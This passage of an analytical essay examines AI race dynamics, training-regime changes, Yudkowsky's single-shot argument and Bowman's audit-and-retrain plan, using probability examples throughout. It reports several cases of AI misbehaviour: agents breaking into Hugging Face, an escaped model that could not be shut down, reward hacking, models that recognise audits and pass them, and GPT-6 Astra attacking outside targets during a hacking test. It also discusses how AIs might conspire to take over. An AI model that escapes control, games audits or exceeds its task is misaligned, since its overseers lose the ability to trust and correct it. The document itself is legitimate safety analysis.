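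Amodei asks for a wait of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14, only under a law that would also bind his rivals. The wait wouldn't stop a company from selling its model, so it would cost less than a full pause of the same length, but it is longer than most models stay in first place. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his plan, reports that he called even the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

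Rivals did not stop with him. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently on 18 November. OpenAI responded within hours with a different proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, gives several reasons not to take the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before listing its shares, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. It also released new versions of two models on 9 November, so the delay didn't affect the products it was selling. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though the blogger concedes that index funds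 had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

These objections suggest that the delay required little sacrifice in the short run and was hard to verify. They don't show that it was fake, and the blogger accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. Outside evaluators with access to training systems could establish the dates fairly easily.

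Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as objecting that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. In the race model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, so a law that protected the leading companies might make the race safer while concentrating power in a way many people would reject. Lehane would address this by exempting start-ups and small developers.

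### When safety helps a company win

Armstrong and colleagues treat every precaution as a handicap. Optimists can reply that a developer also loses customers when its model is unreliable, a point METR made about models that cheat on programming tasks. Unsafe models also invite regulation and lawsuits, and California has already sued OpenAI. Lehane argues that being technically ahead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to use it.

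Amodei thinks safety also helps with recruitment. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him describing how he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

A small change to the race model, which is not in the original paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose customers, staff and regulators repay part of the cost of safety, so that precautions lower a team's score by $ks$ instead of $s$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. When nobody knows any capability, the same reasoning as before gives

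$$s = \frac{\mu}{ken}$$

With five teams, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster is 60% if safety offsets none of the disadvantage it creates ($k = 1$) and 20% if it offsets half ($k = 0.5$).

But some precautions repay their cost more than others. Customers notice when code doesn't run or a chatbot flatters them. They can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only in tests, and they may prefer hidden reasoning if it makes the model cheaper. Ordinary competition therefore gives developers a reason to fix visible failures, which are also the easiest to correct. For hidden failures, $k$ stays close to 1 unless evaluators or regulators can find them and make them costly for developers.

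### Freedom or affordable delays

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a planned release, and Anthropic delayed pretraining. So a crude version of the pessimists' argument, that every company always presses on, is wrong. But OpenAI's pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, much less time than a developer typically stays in first place, and Anthropic's delay was planned to be slightly shorter than a typical stay. Stopping for this long is consistent with the race model, in which a leader can use part of its lead for safety.

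The best evidence of greater freedom to go slowly is older. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That four-month delay is as long as the average lag of open-weight models. Still, a company that holds back a release can keep using the model in its own research, so the delay reduces its revenue more than its capability. Anthropic also had a lead of several months, and its new policy still allows for a pause in that situation.

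No leading developer is known to have kept its training paused while a rival passed it, and none gave up long-horizon training. OpenAI resumed its training with better monitoring and tighter barriers, so it used its freedom to decide when and how to continue long-horizon training. The pauses provide almost no evidence about whether it could have chosen to give up that kind of training.

Companies may be able to go more slowly than they do, however. After holding back Mythos and delaying pretraining, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, which UA.News describes as the largest such sale in history. Investors evidently didn't consider the delays ruinous. Mowshowitz also points out that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic could have delayed longer and lost first place without giving up the influence it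 cites as its reason for competing.

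## The next changes of regime and the single-shot premise, 2026 onward

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the single-shot premise in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. He wanted to correct critics who thought his 2022 argument denied that developers could learn anything from weaker AIs. The question is still whether developers can learn enough when nobody can safely test the conditions that matter most.

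Developers could in fact learn most of what they need and still fail. Suppose safety depends on ten separate fixes, and each has a 90% chance of still working in a much more powerful AI. The chance that all ten work is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If each fix has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work rises to about 90%. The example assumes that the fixes fail independently and that a single failure is fatal, though neither has to be true. But it shows why having learned a lot isn't enough to answer Yudkowsky's argument.

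### Space probes and the Maginot Line

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

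Another of Yudkowsky's examples involves the correction loop more directly. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates, including one to fix the mistake. OpenAI had a much milder version of this problem in September 2026, when its mechanism for shutting down an escaped model failed.

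The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France built along its borders after the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through it, long enough for France to send troops. In 1940 Germany came through the Ardennes, and France fell. A commenter, citing the historian Bret Devereaux, objected that France built the line to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it. This correction doesn't weaken the argument much, because French war games had suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and the commanders ignored them.

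Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a worse position than NASA or France, because an AI too weak to win has reason to behave well whatever its motives. He compares testing such an AI to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

### How much carries over

Several commenters replied that they had never denied there would be a critical attempt. They disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much carries over from weaker AIs to stronger ones, and one pointed out that nothing in his essay could settle this question. Historical analogies show that a project can fail despite careful preparation, but not how often this happens.

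Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, thinks there is some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work on weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. How much it helps depends on how long developers have with those AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* also includes the similarity condition, and a change of training regime makes the weaker AIs less similar to the stronger ones.

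Another commenter observed that both sides in a war get only one chance and one of them often wins, so a single chance doesn't by itself make success unlikely. But an army only has to make fewer mistakes than its enemy, while a space probe has to work. The commenter sided with Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is. A misaligned AI might also get only one chance to take over, but the commenter doubted that people would respond to a failed attempt in a way that prevented the next one.

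The most hopeful reply is that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could align AIs that are about as good at research as humans, then have those AIs do the rest of the alignment work. This plan still has a critical attempt, and perhaps several, because the AIs could all conspire to take over, do the work badly after the handover, or build a superintelligence that turns out to be misaligned.

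A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes "first" from "critical". An attempt is critical if failure is unacceptable, and it can be more or less of a first attempt. Sending astronauts up in the eleventh copy of a proven capsule is hardly a first attempt, but putting a rocket into orbit is one if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere. The commenter says that an AI is more of a first attempt if, among other things, its architecture, training process or set of training environments is different.

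The same commenter gave rough odds. If developers faced one critical attempt and were only as optimistic as people usually are about their own projects, they might have a two-thirds chance of success. If two independent attempts like that both had to succeed, the chance of failure would be 5/9, or 56%. After accounting for competitive pressure and how poorly people understand AI, the commenter put the chance of failure at 80% or 90%. These are personal judgements, but they show how quickly moderate risks add up when several attempts must all succeed.

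### If the attempt and the regime change coincide

None of these authors asks how the odds depend on when the critical attempt comes relative to a regime change, so the comparison below is a reconstruction.

| When the critical attempt comes | What is new | What developers can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Together with a regime change | The AI's power and its training | Failures under the old regime, and small trials of the new one |
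| Soon after a regime change | The AI's power, and any failures of the regime that take time to appear | The new regime's early failures |
| Long after a regime change | Mainly the AI's power | Years of failures and repairs at survivable levels |

The history of reward hacking suggests how long "long after" needs to be. Developers found a partial remedy 14 months after o1-preview, so they would not have had it for a critical attempt made within the first year.

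Regime changes can raise capability quickly, so an AI is more likely to cross a dangerous threshold during one than their rarity would suggest. Suppose ordinary progress adds 14 points a year to a capability index, and one regime change adds another 10 points at once. Over two years, the index rises by 38 points. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, there is a 26% chance that the AI crosses it during the regime change.

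One conclusion is that developers should adopt a risky regime early, while their models are too weak to do irreversible harm, and study it for as long as possible. But the new regime also speeds up progress, which brings the critical attempt closer, so early adoption makes sense only if the extra experience is worth more than the lost time. Trying the regime on small models while the main models stay on the old one would avoid much of this speedup, but small models may not show the failures that matter.

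### What five successes would prove

Suppose developers had made five survivable regime changes and handled all of them well. The rule of succession, a formula from probability theory, gives an estimate for the next. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials,

$$P(\text{next succeeds}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule begins by treating every possible success rate $p$ as equally likely. Five successes make high rates more plausible, in proportion to $p^5$, and the average of $p$ is then

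$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^6\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^5\,dp} = \frac{1/7}{1/6} = \frac{6}{7}$$

This is about 86%, which leaves a one in seven chance of a failure that nobody can undo. The chance that the next $k$ changes all succeed is $6/(6+k)$, which falls to two thirds for three changes and keeps falling. Developers therefore need either the risk to shrink with each change or the number of dangerous changes to be small. Marks expects the number to be limited, because eventually either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the remaining changes.

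The 6/7 figure also assumes that the next change is of the same kind as the first five. If it isn't, the first five don't count as trials, and the rule gives 1/2, which only reflects a lack of evidence. Someone who thinks both cases are equally likely should average the two figures, which gives about 68%. One commenter made the same point without the formula, writing that people might survive many attempts and then face one that is both lethal and unlike the others.

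In practice, developers have no such record. If success means fixing a regime's main flaw before the next regime arrives, they failed with both human ratings and checkable tasks. No successes in two trials gives a 1/4 probability of success in the next. Developers have a perfect record if success means only that humanity survived, but that record is nearly worthless as evidence, since the models from those regimes could not have killed everyone however badly developers handled them.

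### When a new regime might arrive

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates how soon AI might undergo a deeper change. He is responding to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses "paradigm" to mean a breakthrough as large as the transformer or deep learning, which is bigger than most changes of training regime.

He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects its replacement in about nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives 16 years and a 25% chance within five. He doesn't write out a formula, but a common version of the law gives the same numbers. If $a$ is the current paradigm's age, the chance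 of a replacement within time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

This equals 25% when $t = a/3$, and 50% when $t = a$. o1-preview was 27 months old in December 2026, so the formula gives a 25% chance of another change on that scale within nine months. The estimate is crude because it ignores everything except age. Alexander thinks it is too low, if anything, because far more people now work on AI and AIs increasingly help them.

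His argument about computing power matters more for iteration. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he says developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computers, so a company willing to bet on a new paradigm could train it at enormous scale almost immediately. Researchers had years to study RLHF while it was still weak, and they would not have that time with the new paradigm.

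Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky new paradigms as long as scaling keeps working. If scaling stops working, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* similarly took o1 as a sign that companies can innovate when existing methods stop producing gains. On this view, companies will change regime when they are most anxious to restore progress, and so less likely to be cautious. But if the next regime will come from proposals that already exist, safety researchers can test those proposals on small models now.

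Some alignment researchers conclude that today's safety work must survive further changes of paradigm. One argued in an online discussion that such a change is almost certain before superintelligence, and that progress on the small problems of the current paradigm probably won't carry over. Leaving all the research to AIs wouldn't solve this, because people would still need to recognise work that looks good but fails under the next paradigm.

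Another researcher replied that people may not need a new paradigm before AIs can take over all the technical work, because they could assess whether an AI has good judgement without checking each piece of its alignment research. This researcher guessed that very careful use of current methods could reduce the risk of handing off to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. The first researcher conceded that somebody could try to reach superintelligence with today's methods by turning down every opportunity to change them, but thought this very unlikely. The disagreement returned to whether developers would choose to do so.

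### Models that keep learning

Developers currently finish training a model, test it and release it with fixed weights. Under continual learning, the weights would keep changing while the model was in use. If tests took two weeks and the model updated daily, customers would be using a model 14 updates newer than the tested one by the time the results came in.

Small risks would also accumulate. If each daily update had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one in a year would be

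$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 31\%$$

There might be no identifiable critical attempt, because a model could become dangerous on an ordinary working day. The AI Futures Project commenter suggests that a model could obey its rules during testing because of a particular mix of beliefs and desires, then change its mind after long discussions with thousands of copies of itself. The commenter compares this to testing a car for a day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

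A weak form of the problem can occur without any change to the weights, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents influenced one another through their message board. The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and the company's dates imply that the model finished a major mathematics project by 5 September, while still in training.

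Developers could avoid much of the danger by collecting what a model learns, testing the changes together and releasing them in batches. They could also keep old versions to go back to. When GPT-4o was rolled back in 2025, users lost a few days' changes, but a company whose model had spent a year learning its business would lose that year's learning. Developers could still stop or reverse continual learning, but they would lose more by doing so, and rivals with faster updates would add to the pressure to continue.

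### AI-led research

If AIs design new training methods, developers may have to approve regimes faster than anyone can study them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on how much of this work its Claude models already do:

| Measure | Result | Caveat from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, so it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
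| Staff estimates of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview | Median of about 4 times their output without AI | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | From about 3 times faster in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Choosing a better next research step than a human did | From 51% of cases in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Only covers moments when the researcher took a detour; about 20% when the researcher had chosen well |

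The staff estimates are the weakest evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and how it framed its questions. But METR also thought the report had missed the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Most of these figures concern carrying out research that people have chosen. Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at deciding what to work on, and that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. So the figures are mainly evidence that improvement within a regime will speed up. But a new regime doesn't always need a paradigm-shifting idea. Researchers knew about reinforcement learning and chains of thought before o1, and much of the work was making them function together at scale. Fast experiments could help with that kind of work.

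AI would also speed up safety research, but perhaps by less. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. About 22 months passed between ChatGPT and o1-preview. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work behind such a change ten times faster. The interval shrinks to

$$22 \times (0.1 + 0.9/10) \approx 4.2 \text{ months}$$

Now suppose a repair that once took 14 months can speed up by the same factor, but only for half of the work, because the rest involves waiting for failures to appear in use. It would take

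$$14 \times (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 7.7 \text{ months}$$

The repair becomes almost twice as fast but no longer finishes before the next change of regime. The percentages are invented, and the repair would still finish in time if safety work turned out to be as easy to automate as capability work.

In April 2026, Anthropic got an encouraging result on whether AIs can do alignment work. Its agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so it is still unclear how much of AIs'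 alignment work will carry over to them.

People might also ignore the AIs' warnings. The AI Futures Project commenter reports that in several of the group's war games, the AIs told company heads that they couldn't reliably align the next generation without more time, and the heads overruled them because of competition. These were role-playing exercises, so they are evidence only of what the participants found plausible, not of what real executives would do.

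### Catching and fixing misalignment

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, made one of the clearest cases for iteration in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He compares developers to a child at a bowling alley, whose badly aimed ball still reaches the pins because bumpers block the gutters. Developers can't yet predict whether an attempt to align a model will succeed, so Bowman wants them to concentrate on noticing when it has failed:

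1. Train the model with the best available methods, and audit it several times along the way.
2. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause.
3. Go back to a point before the problem began, change the training and try again.
4. Once the model passes, release it gradually and keep monitoring it. If new signs appear, return to step 2.

The audits would use methods that are as independent of each other as possible, such as examining the network's internal activity, trying to provoke bad behaviour and reading its reasoning. Bowman thinks about half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI roughly as capable as a human expert. In his early, modest example, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and partially reduced it.

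The benefit of running several audits depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If six audits each miss 40% of misaligned models independently, only $0.4^6$, or 0.4%, of those models pass all six. But if 10% of misaligned models can recognise every audit and behave well throughout, 10.4% pass all six, and adding more audits of the same sort hardly reduces that share.

Bowman also warns that repeated attempts select for models that can pass the audits. How much this matters depends on how often training produces an aligned model to begin with. Let $a$ be that probability and $m$ the share of misaligned models that pass. If every aligned model passes, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

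$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)m}$$

| Chance that training produces an aligned model | Misaligned models that pass | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 2 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 2 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 19 | 93% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 7 | 34% |

This version leaves out learning from failed attempts, which should raise $a$, and training that teaches a model to pass the audits, which would raise $m$. Even so, it shows why developers should be suspicious of a success that comes after many failed attempts. In his plan, Bowman likewise advises developers to change course if they keep failing in the same way.

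GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face attack is hard to interpret. The model never targeted the surrounding systems, but Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, thinks OpenAI may have taught it which kinds of cheating would be caught without making it less inclined to cheat. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the company had developed its methods long before the attack and that the test was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning.

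An outside test was less reassuring, which supports Bowman's case for having several tests. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked the software supply chain of targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute couldn't tell how it would act in a real one.

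A regime change can also damage the bumpers. When Bowman listed what a model would have to do to evade them, he assumed that models would not get much better at reasoning without writing it down. Astra's ability to solve harder problems without written reasoning has weakened that assumption, and a regime that trained models to reason in numbers could remove one bumper. Bowman expects the approach to fail eventually, once AIs become much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. He hopes that by then aligned AI researchers will be able to help people. He also admits that the plan works only if competition and regulation let developers take the time they need.

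### What each conclusion assumes

The main conclusions in this debate need different premises, and evidence for one premise may not help with the others.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Practice on weaker AIs will be enough | The worst failures appear at survivable levels, developers fix them in time, and the fixes still work in a more powerful AI |
| Practice on weaker AIs won't be enough | At least one fatal failure appears only in a more powerful AI, and no existing safeguard happens to prevent it |
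| Developers should avoid regime changes before a critical attempt | They can tell that the attempt is near, and rivals won't make the change instead |
| AIs can do the remaining alignment work | People can align those AIs first, recognise bad work from them, and give them enough time |
| Catching and fixing misalignment will work for early human-level AI | The audits don't all fail together, training produces aligned models fairly often, and developers are willing to go back and retrain |

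Long before a critical attempt, developers could take the fixes that worked under one training regime, apply them to small models trained under the next, and publish how many still worked. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues provided one such result in 2025, when they found that RLHF only partly repaired a model that had learned to reward hack. A few dozen more results would help researchers estimate how often fixes carry over, which Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about, but only for AIs too weak to overpower humans.
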